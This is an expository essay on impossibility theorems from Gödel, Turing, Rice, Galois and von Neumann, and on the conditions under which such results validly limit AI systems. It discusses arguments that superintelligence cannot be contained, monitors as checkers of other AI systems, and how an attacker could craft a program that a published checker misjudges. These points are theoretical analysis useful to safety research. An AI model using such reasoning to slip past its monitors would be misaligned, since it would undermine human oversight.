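# When impossibility theorems apply to AI systems: Gödel, Galois, undecidability and the conditions for a valid transfer

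## What an impossibility theorem proves

An impossibility theorem proves that no method of a defined class meets a defined standard of success on a defined class of problems. The most famous are Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 and Alan Turing's 1936 results on what machines can compute. Because these concern reasoning and computation, people have long drawn conclusions from them about artificial intelligence. Some hold that mathematics already shows what AI cannot do, or why nobody can make it safe. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), for example, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue from Turing's work that total containment of a machine far more intelligent than any human is impossible in principle. Others reply that such arguments misapply the theorems. Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) recommends impossibility theorems as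 a guide for safety research, but even it concedes that some of them are very specific or carry implicit assumptions that limit their application.

Judging a case like this requires knowing exactly what the theorem covers, and an old example from geometry shows the parts. No one can divide every angle into exactly three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked straightedge. The methods here are the constructions those two tools allow, the problems are all angles, and the standard is exactness. The impossibility disappears if any of these is relaxed. A ruler with two marks on it is enough to trisect any angle. The original tools can trisect a right angle exactly, and they can trisect any angle approximately, with an error as small as one likes. The theorem that no formula in arithmetic and roots solves every equation of the fifth degree has the same three parts, and so do the results below,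 though their classes of methods take longer to describe.

### Formal systems

Gödel's theorems limit formal systems. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of proof for which a computer program can check whether a statement is an axiom and whether each line of a supposed proof follows from earlier lines by the rules. Robinson arithmetic, a very weak theory of the whole numbers, is an example with only seven axioms. One amounts to "adding zero to a number changes nothing", and another to "adding the successor of y to x gives the successor of x + y", where the successor of a number is the next one up. These axioms give a proof that 1 + 1 = 2 that can be checked without understanding what a number is. The second 1 is the successor of 0, so 1 + 1 is the successor of 1 + 0. Since 1 + 0 is 1, 1 + 1 is the successor of 1, which is 2.

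A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In ordinary logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system is useless. A system is sound if it proves only true statements. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can be unsound. For example, a system whose only arithmetical axiom is "2 + 2 = 5" is consistent because nothing in it contradicts that axiom. A system is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. One example is the theory of whole numbers with addition but without multiplication, which Mojżesz Presburger proved complete in 1929.

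### Gödel's two theorems

The first incompleteness theorem, in the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives it after an improvement by J. Barkley Rosser in 1936, runs as follows. Let F be a system such that

- a program can tell which statements are axioms of F (it is enough that a program can list them, since any theory with a listable set of axioms also has a checkable one);
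- F contains Robinson arithmetic, or can express and prove a translation of it;
- F is consistent.

Then the language of F contains a sentence that F neither proves nor disproves.

The theorem fails if any of its conditions is dropped. It does not apply to Presburger's theory because that theory lacks multiplication. More surprisingly, Alfred Tarski found that the elementary theory of the real numbers is complete even though it has both addition and multiplication. This is possible because the theory has no way to pick out the whole numbers among the reals. The theory whose axioms are all the true sentences of whole-number arithmetic is consistent and complete, but no program can list its axioms. An inconsistent system is trivially complete, since it proves everything.

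Gödel's proof turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers by giving every formula and every proof a code number, much as a computer stores text as digits. Because a program can check proofs, arithmetic can express the relation "x is the code of a proof of the formula with code y", and F can prove each true case of it and refute each false one. Arithmetic can then also express that a formula is provable in F, by saying that some number is the code of a proof of it.

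The next step is to construct a sentence that refers to itself. If n is the code of a formula with one blank, let s(n) be the code of the sentence produced by writing the number n into that blank. Computing s(n) is mechanical, so arithmetic can express it too. The formula "no number is the code of a proof of the sentence with code s(…)" has one blank and its own code, say m. Writing m into the blank produces the Gödel sentence G, "no number is the code of a proof of the sentence with code s(m)". By the definition of s, the sentence with code s(m) is G. F therefore proves the equivalence "G if and only if G has no proof in F".

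Suppose that F proved G. The proof would have a code number, and F could verify that this number codes a proof of G, so F would prove that G is provable. But F also proves that G holds only if G is not provable, so F would prove the negation of G as well and be inconsistent. Suppose instead that F proved the negation of G. Then F would prove that some number is the code of a proof of G, while also proving for each particular number, 0, 1, 2 and so on, that it is not such a code. A sound system cannot do that, but a merely consistent one could, so Gödel needed an assumption somewhat stronger than consistency. Rosser later showed that consistency is enough if a slightly different sentence is used.

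If F is consistent then G is true, since G holds exactly when F does not prove it. The theorem concerns proof in one particular system at a time, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a common misunderstanding to conclude, as popular accounts do, that there are truths nobody can ever prove. If we add G to the axioms of F, the new system proves G in one line. That system has a different Gödel sentence, which we can add in turn, and so on without end. Adding the negation of G to F instead also gives a consistent system, because F does not prove G, but that system proves a falsehood. A system strong enough for serious mathematics can therefore be consistent and still unsound.

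The second incompleteness theorem concerns whether F can prove its own consistency. Let Con(F) be the arithmetical sentence "no number is the code of a proof in F that 0 = 1". If F is consistent, has checkable axioms as before, and contains slightly more arithmetic than the first theorem needs (Robinson arithmetic plus a limited principle of induction is enough), then F does not prove Con(F). The essential step, as Detlefsen (1998) explains in *Gödel’s theorems*, is to prove inside F that if F is consistent, then G. A proof of Con(F) would then yield a proof of G, which the first theorem rules out. The second theorem also requires the formula for "provable" to behave as provability should. For instance, F must be able to show that whatever follows from provable statements by the rules is itself provable. With the artificial notion of provability that Rosser devised, F can prove a sentence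 that looks like a statement of its own consistency.

The second theorem leaves open whether anyone can know that mathematics is consistent. In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, using a form of induction that Peano arithmetic cannot justify. A proof of Con(F) within F would do little to reassure someone who doubted F's consistency, because an inconsistent F proves every statement, including Con(F).

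### What counts as a program

The phrase "a program can check" has so far stood for an idea that had no exact definition in 1931. Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) supplied the definition that convinced Gödel. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape, divided into squares, on which it reads and writes one symbol at a time. Its current state and the symbol under its reading head determine whether it writes or erases a symbol, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. Turing's first example uses four states to print 0 and 1 alternately for ever, on every other square. In the first state the machine prints 0 and moves right, in the second it moves right, in the third it prints 1 and moves right, and in the fourth it moves right and returns to the first. Machines with more states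 and symbols can do arithmetic, check proofs, or imitate any other Turing machine from a description of it.

A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if a single program answers every question in the class correctly and always finishes. For example, some formulas that combine simple statements with "and", "or" and "not" are true whether those statements are true or false. A program can check whether a given formula is one of these by trying every combination of true and false. Thirty simple statements have more than a billion combinations, so this method is slow, but it always finishes. A class is undecidable if no single program can answer every question in it correctly and always finish. The definition requires a single program for the whole class because any one question alone is trivially decidable. Either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" answers it correctly,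 even if nobody knows which. Logicians also apply "undecidable" to a single sentence, such as G, that a given system neither proves nor disproves, but "independent of the system" is a less confusing term for that.

Turing's theorems are about Turing machines. Extending their conclusions to every mechanical method requires a further premise, the Church–Turing thesis that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* gives four conditions for a method to be effective: it consists of finitely many exact instructions, it produces its result in finitely many steps, a person could in principle follow it with paper and pencil, and following it takes no insight or ingenuity. The last condition rules out an instruction such as "think hard until you see the answer". Long multiplication meets all four.

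This is a thesis and not a theorem because one side of it is an informal idea. Turing admitted that arguments for it must in the end be "appeals to intuition". The evidence is still very strong. Every effective method that anyone has examined can be carried out by a Turing machine, and the many independent attempts to define computability, some of which look nothing like Turing's, all define exactly the same functions. The thesis is not a claim that every physical process, or every human thought, is a computation; Turing was analysing what a human clerk does when calculating by rote. The thesis is hardly needed for software on an ordinary digital computer, since a Turing machine with enough tape can imitate such software step by step, but it matters much more in arguments about human minds.

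### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is the class of questions "does program p halt when it runs on input x?", one for each program and input. A program that answered them all could settle Goldbach's conjecture, for example, by determining whether a short program ever halts if it searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes and stops when it finds one.

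No such program exists. The usual proof takes only a few steps. Hamkins and Nenu (2024) set it out in *Did Turing Prove the Undecidability of the Halting Problem?* before turning to its history.

1. Suppose there were a checker H that takes any program p and any input x, always finishes, and correctly outputs "halts" or "runs for ever".
2. Use H as a component of a new program, q, which takes the text of a program p as its input. First, q runs H to find out whether p would halt with its own text as input.
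3. If H outputs "halts", q goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs for ever", q stops at once.
4. Now run q on its own text. H has to give one of its two outputs about this very run. If the output is "halts", q loops for ever. If it is "runs for ever", q stops.
5. Either way H is wrong about q, although by assumption H is never wrong. So there is no such H.

Stephen Kleene published this self-referential proof in 1952, though textbooks usually credit it to Turing, and Martin Davis named the halting problem in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the word "halt" does not occur in Turing's paper, and that his machines were meant to run for ever, printing the digits of a number. He proved that it is undecidable whether a machine prints infinitely many digits and, from that, whether a machine ever prints a given symbol. Turing does seem to have known a proof for halting. The computer scientist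 Christopher Strachey (1965) recalled hearing one from him in 1953, forgetting it, and later finding that it fitted into a three-line routine that loops if its checker predicts that it will stop. The result itself is secure, and Boyer and Moore (1982), in *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, had a computer check every step.

The program q contains the checker H, so a different checker has a different q, and a second checker may be right about the q on which the first fails. The proof therefore does not produce a program whose behaviour is unknowable. The theorem has an every-method form, meaning that every method fails on some problem, but the problem may differ from method to method. Gödel's first theorem has the same form, since the sentence G depends on the system F and a stronger system can prove G. In the single-problem form, every method in the class fails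 on the same problem. For example, no expression in arithmetic and roots gives the solutions of the fifth-degree equation x⁵ − x − 1 = 0.

The standard of success is also very high, because H must always answer and must never err. The theorem does not rule out a checker that never errs but sometimes outputs "don't know", such as one that runs a program for a million steps and outputs "halts" only if the program has stopped by then.

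### From halting to other problems

Most undecidability proofs use a reduction instead of repeating the argument with q. A reduction translates one problem into another, so that solving the second would solve the first. For example, suppose we want to decide whether a program ever prints a star. Given any program and input, rewrite the program so that it prints a star just before it halts and at no other time. The new program prints a star if and only if the old one halts. A method for the printing problem would therefore give a method for the halting problem, and since none exists for halting, none exists for printing. The direction of the translation matters. Translating a problem into the halting problem does not show that the problem is hard, because easy problems can be translated into hard ones too.

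The same idea derives a form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem from Turing's result. Suppose that some sound formal system could prove, for every program and input, either that the program halts or that it does not. A program could then solve the halting problem by checking all possible proofs in order of length until it found one that settled the case. Turing showed that no program can solve the halting problem, so every sound formal system that can state these questions leaves some of them undecided. This proof is shorter than Gödel's, but it assumes soundness, whereas Rosser needed only consistency.

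H. G. Rice used a reduction to prove the most general result of this kind, which is also the one that writers on AI safety cite most often. Rice's theorem is about properties that depend only on what a program computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs and on which inputs it never finishes. If some programs have such a property and others do not, no single program can decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

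To see why, suppose a checker could tell from a program's text whether the program computes squares. Given any program a and input i, we can write a new program that takes a number n, runs a on i, ignores the result, and then outputs n squared. If a halts on i, the new program computes squares. If a does not halt on i, the new program never finishes running a and outputs nothing. We could therefore find out whether a halts on i by giving the new program to the checker. A similar construction works for any other property the theorem covers.

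Rice's theorem applies only to properties of what a program computes, but people often drop this restriction when they retell it. Alfonseca and colleagues state it as the claim that any non-trivial property of a Turing machine is undecidable, where "non-trivial" means only that some programs have the property and some do not. Taken literally, that is false. "Has fewer than fifty states" and "stops within a thousand steps on input 0" are both non-trivial, yet we can decide the first by counting the states and the second by running the program for a thousand steps. These properties concern how a program is written or how it runs, so two programs that compute the same function can differ in them.

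The original paper, *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953), states the result in terms of the sets of numbers that programs list. A second, less well-known theorem in the paper shows that even for programs guaranteed to produce an output for every input, no general method can determine from the program whether the complete set of its outputs has a given non-trivial property. The difficulty therefore doesn't come only from programs that fail to finish. There are infinitely many inputs, and no finite amount of testing rules out an unexpected output on a later one. But the theorem rules out only a *general* method, and Rice added that "special methods for particular functions" will exist. For example, a programmer who writes a three-line routine for squaring numbers can prove that it works.

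## What must hold before a theorem limits an AI system

Drawing a conclusion about AI systems from an impossibility theorem such as Rice's requires a further step, called a transfer, which needs its own premises.

The Königsberg bridge problem shows why such premises matter. The city had four areas of land joined by seven bridges, and Leonhard Euler proved in the 1730s that no walk could cross every bridge exactly once. In modern terms, each area is a point and each bridge is a line between two points. A walk that crosses every line once uses two lines each time it passes through a point, one to arrive and one to leave, so only the points where it starts and ends can have an odd number of lines. In Königsberg, all four points had an odd number. The theorem applies to the city because each bridge corresponds to one line and walkers have no other way across the water, so it does not apply to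 someone who can also cross by boat.

In the philosophy of science, the mapping view holds that mathematics applies to a physical system when a mapping links the system to a mathematical structure and preserves the relations that matter. Molinini (2024) calls this the most influential approach to the question and associates it with Christopher Pincock and with Bueno and Colyvan (2011), in *An Inferential Conception of the Application of Mathematics*. Bueno and a co-author (2019), writing on physical laws, divide an application into three steps: representing the system in mathematics, deriving a result there, and interpreting the result physically. A proof secures only the second step. McCullough-Benner (2022), in *A robustly inferential conception of the role of mathematics in science*, puts more weight on inference. On this account, the mathematics specifies which inferences must preserve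 truth if the representation is accurate. Most disputed transfers fail to meet that condition. The mapping view may not cover every application, though. Rizza (2013), in *The applicability of mathematics*, uses a problem in the design of elections to argue that some applications are of a different kind.

### Three kinds of transfer

In a literal application, the AI system itself satisfies the theorem's hypotheses. Suppose a company promises that its AI system will always finish and correctly determine whether any given program halts. If the system is a program, Turing's argument shows that the promise is false, regardless of the system's size or training. A literal application requires only evidence that the system meets every hypothesis.

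A reduction, like the one from the halting problem to programs that print a star, must translate the problem already known to be impossible into the problem that the AI system faces, not the reverse. It must also include a proof that the translation preserves the answers.

An analogy of proof copies the structure of a proof without its hypotheses. The halting proof, for instance, constructs a program that does the opposite of whatever a halting checker outputs. A person could likewise do the opposite of whatever an AI system predicts, but Turing's theorem is about programs and halting, so a limit on predicting people needs a new proof. That proof must assume that the person hears the prediction before acting and is able and willing to defy it. The argument then works, but only for announced predictions, so an AI system's predictions can still be right every time if the person doesn't learn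 them before acting.

Analogies of this kind have been very productive in mathematics. The halting proof has much the same structure as Georg Cantor's nineteenth-century proof that no list can contain every infinite sequence of digits. But the result about programs still needed its own definitions and proof.

### AI as solver and AI as object

In a theorem, an AI system can be either the solver, which is the method that the theorem limits, like the company's halting checker, or the object, which is the thing that a method must judge. When engineers ask whether an AI system's program will ever delete a certain file, the AI system is the object, and any impossibility result limits the engineers' method of checking.

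Confusing the roles leads to bad inferences. Alfonseca and colleagues, who argue that no program can check every program for harm, treat the superintelligent machine as the object. Their theorem limits the checker, and it holds whether or not the program being checked is intelligent. It is therefore not evidence that intelligence makes a machine impossible to analyse, or that the machine's own abilities are limited. Similarly, a theorem that limits AI systems as solvers does not show that they are safe, since a system that cannot decide every halting question may still be very good at breaking into computers.

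If one AI system monitors another, the monitor is the solver and the monitored system is the object, so the theorem's hypotheses need checking for both. A system that predicts its own behaviour is both solver and object.

### Definitions, hypotheses and translations

Brcic and Yampolskiy sort impossibility theorems relevant to AI into five categories by the source of the impossibility. Deductive results, including those of Gödel, Turing and Rice, come from the limits of proof and computation. Indistinguishability results arise when the available observations fit more than one possibility. Inductive results limit learning from data; for example, no learner can generalise without some assumption beyond the data. Tradeoff results show that certain requirements cannot all be met at once, as Kenneth Arrow showed for voting systems. Intractability results concern tasks that are possible in principle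 but require more time, memory or human attention than is available.

The categories do not show whether a given theorem applies to a given system. That can depend on implicit assumptions, which the survey found in some theorems. For example, one argument holds that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system more intelligent than they are. According to the survey, its proof relies on an unstated definition of superhuman intelligence.

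There is no standard test for whether a theorem limits an AI system. The seven conditions below draw on logic, the philosophy of science and published criticism of particular arguments, and someone else might reasonably divide them differently. Let M be the theorem's class of methods, P its class of problems, and S(m, p) the statement that method m succeeds on problem p. For the claim about AI, let A be the class of systems, Q the class of problems, and T(a, q) the statement that system a meets the claim's standard of success on problem q. The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", ¬ means "not", and ⇒ means "implies".

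Condition 1 is that the claim has definite content. It must be possible to write it as, for instance,

∀a in A ∃q in Q: ¬T(a, q),

with A, Q and T all defined. Brcic and Yampolskiy describe a failing example, the claim that no human can completely understand a fully accurate explanation of certain decisions by an AI system. They note that the argument vaguely equates understanding with checking a proof and never defines how to measure accuracy. Without those definitions, no theorem can support the claim or refute it.

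Condition 2 is that the AI systems meet the theorem's hypotheses. If they are the solvers, the formula is

a is in M, for every a in A.

A robot that trisects angles with a marked ruler fails this condition, because the classical theorem covers only an unmarked straightedge. A chatbot that asserts both a statement and its negation also fails it if the chatbot's assertions are treated as the theorems of a formal system and the impossibility theorem covers only consistent systems. If the AI systems are the objects, they must be among the things that the theorem's problems are about, and the methods for judging them must belong to M.

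Condition 3 concerns the translation. Let f turn each problem p of the theorem into a problem f(p) of the kind that the AI system faces, and let "a after f" be the procedure of translating a problem and then giving it to a. The condition is

T(a, f(p)) ⇒ S(a after f, p), and f(p) is in Q, for every a in A and p in P.

The transfer is then a short proof. Suppose a succeeded on every problem in Q. It would succeed on every f(p), so "a after f" would succeed on every p in P. If "a after f" is one of the methods in M, the theorem rules this out, so a must fail on some problem in Q. In a literal application the translation changes nothing, and this condition is trivial.

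The requirement that f(p) be in Q is easy to overlook. Consider a checker for traffic-light software that must determine whether a controller will ever show green in both directions. Given any program and input, we can write a controller that keeps all its lights red while it runs the program on that input, then turns them all green if the program halts. A checker that handled every possible controller would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists. But this proof uses controllers that run arbitrary programs, whereas a controller that a city installs might cycle through only forty states, all of which a checker can inspect. The condition therefore holds if Q is every controller that anyone could write, but fails if Q is only the controllers that engineers would consider installing. In that second case, the theorem does not show that the checker will ever give the city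 a wrong answer or no answer.

### The order of the quantifiers

Condition 4 is that the quantifiers match, or at least that the theorem's form implies the claim's. Compare the two forms:

- every-method form: ∀m ∃p: ¬S(m, p)
- single-problem form: ∃p ∀m: ¬S(m, p)

The symbols appear in the order in which the choices are made, so the problem can depend on the method only in the every-method form. The single-problem form implies the every-method form, because the same problem works for every method. An imaginary case with three checkers and three programs shows that the converse is false.

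| | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A | wrong | right | right |
| Checker B | right | wrong | right |
| Checker C | right | right | wrong |

Each of the three checkers fails on some program, but no program makes all three fail, so the every-method form holds and the single-problem form does not. A majority vote of the three would be right every time. But a vote cannot solve the halting problem, because the voting procedure is itself a checker and has its own program q on which it fails. We can keep improving checkers forever without reaching one that never fails, but it does not follow that some program makes them all fail.

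For the halting problem, in fact, the single-problem form is false. One yes-or-no question is never undecidable, because one of two constant programs answers it: here, either the one that always prints "halts" or the one that always prints "runs for ever". So for every problem there is a method that succeeds on it:

∀p ∃m: S(m, p).

This is exactly the negation of the single-problem form.

A finite list of yes-or-no questions is always decidable. Ten questions have 1,024 possible tables of answers, and a program that prints the right table decides them all. Humanity will build only finitely many AI systems. If "is this system safe?" has a definite yes-or-no answer for each, then a program that answers correctly for all of them exists in the mathematical sense, though nobody knows which program it is.

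A constant program can be correct without giving any reason for its answer, and nobody could tell which of the two programs to trust. This is a fair criticism of decidability as a model of knowledge, but it doesn't affect the point about quantifiers. Showing that nobody can *know* the answer to one particular question requires a different theorem.

Unprovability is closer to what such a person wants, because a proof does give a reason. Consider a program that searches through all the proofs of Peano arithmetic and stops if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the program runs for ever, but by Gödel's second theorem Peano arithmetic cannot prove that the program does. Here the system is fixed in advance and the methods are the proofs within it, so the result has the single-problem form, in which no proof in Peano arithmetic establishes one particular true sentence.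 Yet the constant program that prints "runs for ever" answers the question correctly, and Gentzen's consistency proof of 1936 gives a reason to believe the answer, by means that Peano arithmetic lacks. If we allow the system to vary, the result has the every-method form again.

The mismatch occurs whenever an argument about AI moves from "no method can verify every system" to "nobody can verify this system". *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, traces the problem to the difference between arbitrary programs and particular ones. It points out that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem can still be proved. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is quite predictable. CSER also warns that a particular program can still be too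 complicated to predict in practice, and that the unintended consequences of such programs are a real source of risk.

The every-method form is also worrying, most of all when someone can choose the problem after the method is fixed. If a company publishes its checker, an attacker may be able to write a program on which that checker fails, much as q exploits H. An engineer who already has a particular program and can look for a method that suits it is in a much better position.

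The result about fifth-degree equations does have the single-problem form, but what it implies about AI still depends on the other conditions.

### Standards, resources and comparisons with humans

Condition 5 concerns the standard of success. Suppose that the methods and problems in the theorem and the claim are the same. The theorem then supports the claim only if

T(a, q) ⇒ S(a, q).

Anything that counts as success under the claim must also count as success under the theorem. A theorem that rules out perfect success does not rule out success 99 per cent of the time. Brcic and Yampolskiy observe that the proof in the argument about predicting superhuman systems leaves room for predictions that are imperfect and occasional but precise enough to be useful. They ask how much predictability, short of perfection, is sufficient, which cannot be determined from a theorem about perfect prediction.

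"Usually" also needs a definition. The halting theorem shows that every checker fails on at least one of infinitely many questions, but it doesn't show how often the difficult questions arise. A claim that AI systems will *often* fail requires a probability for each problem and a theorem or evidence about the average case. The survey concludes that deductive results rule out a 100 per cent guarantee of safety, but that probabilistic guarantees remain attainable.

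Condition 6 is about resources such as time, memory and the size of the problems. If the theorem covers methods that use at most r of some resource, then

the resources of a must be at most r, for every a in A,

and the problems in Q must be as large as the ones on which the theorem depends. Turing's machines have unlimited tape, and real computers do not. A computer with n bits of memory that receives no further input has only 2ⁿ possible configurations. If it has not stopped after 2ⁿ steps, it must have been in the same configuration twice, and it will repeat itself for ever. A larger machine could therefore decide whether the smaller one halts by running it and counting. Strictly speaking, then, the halting problem for computers of a fixed size is decidable.

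Decidability in principle is of limited practical use, because a system with only 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ configurations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Such checks may well be hopeless in practice, but an argument for that has to rest on a theorem about limited time and memory, or on experience, since undecidability does not apply.

A theorem can also assume fewer resources than the AI system has. A program with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory cannot check whether brackets balance in texts of every length, because it can track only a limited number of open brackets. The same program can do it if given external memory that grows as needed. Likewise, a limit on a model that must answer at once does not by itself limit a system that can write notes or run other software.

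Condition 7 applies only to claims that contrast machines with humans. Such a claim needs a person h, or a group of people, for whom

∀a in A ∃q in Q: ¬T(a, q) and T(h, q).

The theorem shows at most that each system fails somewhere. The claim that a person succeeds where the system fails is about human beings and needs separate support. J. R. Lucas's argument that Gödel's theorem shows minds are not machines depends on that claim.

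Part of Yampolskiy's argument that advanced AI is uncontrollable uses a self-referential construction like Gödel's to show that perfect explicit control, in which a system carries out every order as given, is impossible. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that this proof holds for any sufficiently complex agent, including humans, and even for a person's attempts at self-control. It therefore cannot show that AI is *less* controllable than people. CSER similarly observes of the halting problem that a person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any program, but we would hardly call people "unpredictable in principle" for that reason. Condition 7 does not apply if the claim is only that AI systems have some limit, whether or not humans share it.

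### Von Neumann's proof against hidden variables

In physics, a valid proof famously failed to support the conclusion people drew from it. Quantum mechanics usually predicts only probabilities, so two particles prepared in the same way can give different results in the same experiment. A hidden-variable theory explains this by supposing that the particles differed in some other way that fixed each result in advance. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that seemed to exclude such theories. Three decades later, two physicists still called it an "early and rather decisive answer" to the question.

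Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, identify four assumptions in the proof. The problematic one is that the average of a sum of two quantities equals the sum of their averages, even if no experiment can measure both together.

Electron spin shows how the proof works. In suitable units, measuring spin along any direction gives +1 or −1. Nobody can measure spin along two perpendicular directions, x and y, at the same time, but quantum mechanics also defines their sum as a quantity. Measuring this sum requires a magnet turned to a third direction, halfway between x and y, and the result is always +√2 or −√2 (about ±1.414). If many electrons are prepared so that the sum is certain to be +1.414, measurements along x on some of them average 0.707, and so do measurements along y on others. These two averages add up to 1.414, the average of the sum, as the assumption requires.

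Now suppose that hidden variables fix all three results in advance for each electron. For electrons with the same hidden variables, the average of each quantity is its fixed value. The assumption then requires two of these values to add up to the third, but ±1 plus ±1 is −2, 0 or 2, never ±1.414. So no hidden variables can satisfy the assumption, and the mathematics here is indisputable.

Bell (1966), in *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics*, argued that the rule about averages is a peculiar feature of quantum states. A hidden-variable theory must reproduce the rule for large collections of particles, but there is no reason to impose it on each hidden state, because the three quantities require three different experiments. Bell supported this argument with a small model in which a hidden number between −½ and ½ fixes the result of every possible spin measurement on a particle.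 Averaging over that number gives exactly the quantum predictions. David Bohm had already published a much fuller hidden-variable theory in 1952.

The philosopher and physicist Grete Hermann had made the same objection in 1935, three years after the proof appeared, but hardly anyone noticed. In a passage that Mermin and Schack quote, she writes that the proof "stands or falls with this assumption" and is circular if one insists on the assumption. According to *Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell* (2018), which David Mermin first published in 1993, generations of graduate students who might have tried to build hidden-variable theories "were beaten into submission" by the claim that von Neumann had proved it impossible.

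Scholars still dispute whether von Neumann himself made a mistake. Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, reads the rule about averages as a definition of the sum of two quantities that cannot be measured together. On this reading, the proof excludes only theories whose physical quantities correspond to the mathematical operators of quantum mechanics in the usual way, so it does not exclude Bohm's theory. Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, agrees and adds that von Neumann never claimed to exclude every kind of hidden variable. Mermin and Schack reply that another of the four assumptions already defines such sums, so the rule about averages is a substantive claim that can be false. *Hidden Variables* (2024) attempts to rehabilitate von Neumann's analysis.

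The two sides differ little for the purposes of transfer, since both accept that Bohm's theory is possible and that the proof does not exclude it. The inference that many physicists drew from the proof failed at condition 2, because the theories they wanted to rule out did not have to meet the theorem's hypotheses.

Bell also showed that such an argument is hard to repair. A proof that requires averages to add only for quantities that can be measured together still rules out hidden variables for all but the simplest quantum systems. But Bell found that this stronger proof also tacitly assumes that the result of measuring one quantity does not depend on which others are measured alongside it, and a hidden-variable theory can deny that too.

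### Assumptions that nobody lists

Von Neumann stated his rule about averages explicitly, but in a case that Dardashti (2021) describes in *No-Go Theorems*, the assumption that failed was not among those listed. In the 1960s, particle physicists hoped to unify external symmetries, which concern space and time, with internal symmetries, which relate different types of particle. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved from five explicit conditions that the two could be combined only trivially, with each remaining independent, and work on the problem largely stopped.

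Between 1971 and 1974, three groups with different aims found non-trivial combinations, now known as supersymmetry. None of their original papers mentioned Coleman and Mandula's theorem. The theorem had assumed, without stating it, that a Lie algebra represents the symmetries, and the three groups had used a more general structure without fully realising it. This change in the mathematics representing the physics avoided the theorem's conclusion without dropping any of its five explicit conditions.

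Physicists call an impossibility result a no-go theorem. Dardashti analyses such a theorem as a contradiction between a goal and several other elements, including the physical assumptions, the mathematical structures that represent them, and the framework of the proof. We must give up at least one element, but logic does not determine which. Physicists have often given up the goal because it was the only element that nobody had yet achieved, even when other elements had little support. Dardashti also notes that ruling out a goal does not rule out a weaker goal that it implies, which is the reasoning behind condition 5. He advises treating a no-go theorem at first as a "go theorem", a guide to which assumptions are worth trying to replace. If attempts to replace them fail, the case for impossibility grows stronger.

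This advice carries over to AI only in part. Dardashti contrasts physics with pure mathematics, where people seldom disagree about what a theorem implies, and software is somewhere between the two. We can establish without an experiment that a Turing machine could run any program that runs on an ordinary computer, so that hypothesis is much less risky than an assumption about hidden variables. But before a theorem can apply to words such as "safe", "controlled" and "understands", someone has to choose a mathematical property to stand for each, and a poor choice can go unnoticed as easily as the Lie algebras did. For example, a proof that defines "safe" as a yes-or-no property of everything a program could do on any input does not cover a program that needs to behave well only on the inputs that a surrounding system lets through.

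## The unsolvable quintic and the programs it limits

An equation is solvable by radicals if we can write its solutions from its coefficients using arithmetic and square roots, cube roots and so on. The quadratic formula does this for equations of the second degree. Italian mathematicians found formulas for the third and fourth degrees in the 1500s, and Leonhard Euler believed that every equation could be solved this way. Paolo Ruffini published an incomplete proof to the contrary in 1799, and Niels Henrik Abel gave a complete one in 1824. The Abel–Ruffini theorem states that for the fifth degree and every higher degree, no formula in radicals solves all equations of that degree.

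Some quintics (fifth-degree equations) are still easy to solve. For example, x⁵ − 2 = 0 has the solution ⁵√2. The lack of a general formula also leaves open whether each quintic has its own solution in radicals. Évariste Galois settled this by showing that a polynomial is solvable by radicals exactly when its Galois group is solvable. The Galois group describes the symmetries of the polynomial's roots, the numbers that make the polynomial zero.

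### Symmetries of the roots

The equation x² − 2x − 1 = 0 has the roots r = 1 + √2 and s = 1 − √2. Its coefficients are rational. The rational numbers form a field, meaning that adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing any two of them (except dividing by zero) gives another rational number. The roots are irrational, but they belong to a larger field, called an extension, which consists of all numbers a + b√2 with a and b rational.

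The roots satisfy r + s = 2 and rs = −1, and both equations remain true if we swap r and s. So does every other true equation between r and s that uses only arithmetic and rational numbers, because replacing √2 with −√2 keeps such equations true. The Galois group consists of all the rearrangements of the roots that keep every such equation true. Here there are two, the swap and the rearrangement that moves nothing. If we add √2 to the field of allowed coefficients, the equation r = 1 + √2 becomes admissible. The swap makes this equation false, so only the rearrangement that moves nothing is left, and we have expressed the roots using √2.

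Solving by radicals repeats this step. Each new radical enlarges the field and may shrink the group, and we are finished when the group is trivial. But a radical can shrink the group only in a restricted way. The solutions of zⁿ = a differ from one another by factors that are nth roots of 1. If the field already contains those factors, each symmetry just multiplies the new radical by one of them, and the order of two multiplications makes no difference. (Adding the factors themselves has a similarly commutative effect.)

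The commutator of two symmetries a and b is the result of doing a, then b, then undoing a, then undoing b. On the new radical the four multiplications cancel, so the commutator leaves it unchanged and remains a symmetry after the radical is added to the field. The same is true of every combination of commutators, and together these form the commutator subgroup. A group is solvable if repeatedly replacing it with its commutator subgroup eventually leaves only the trivial rearrangement.

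For three roots, the group of all rearrangements has 6 elements, and the successive subgroups have 3 and 1. For four roots, the sizes are 24, 12, 4 and 1. The cubic and the quartic have formulas because both chains reach 1. For five roots, the group S₅ has 120 elements and every subgroup after it in the chain has 60, so the chain never reaches 1.

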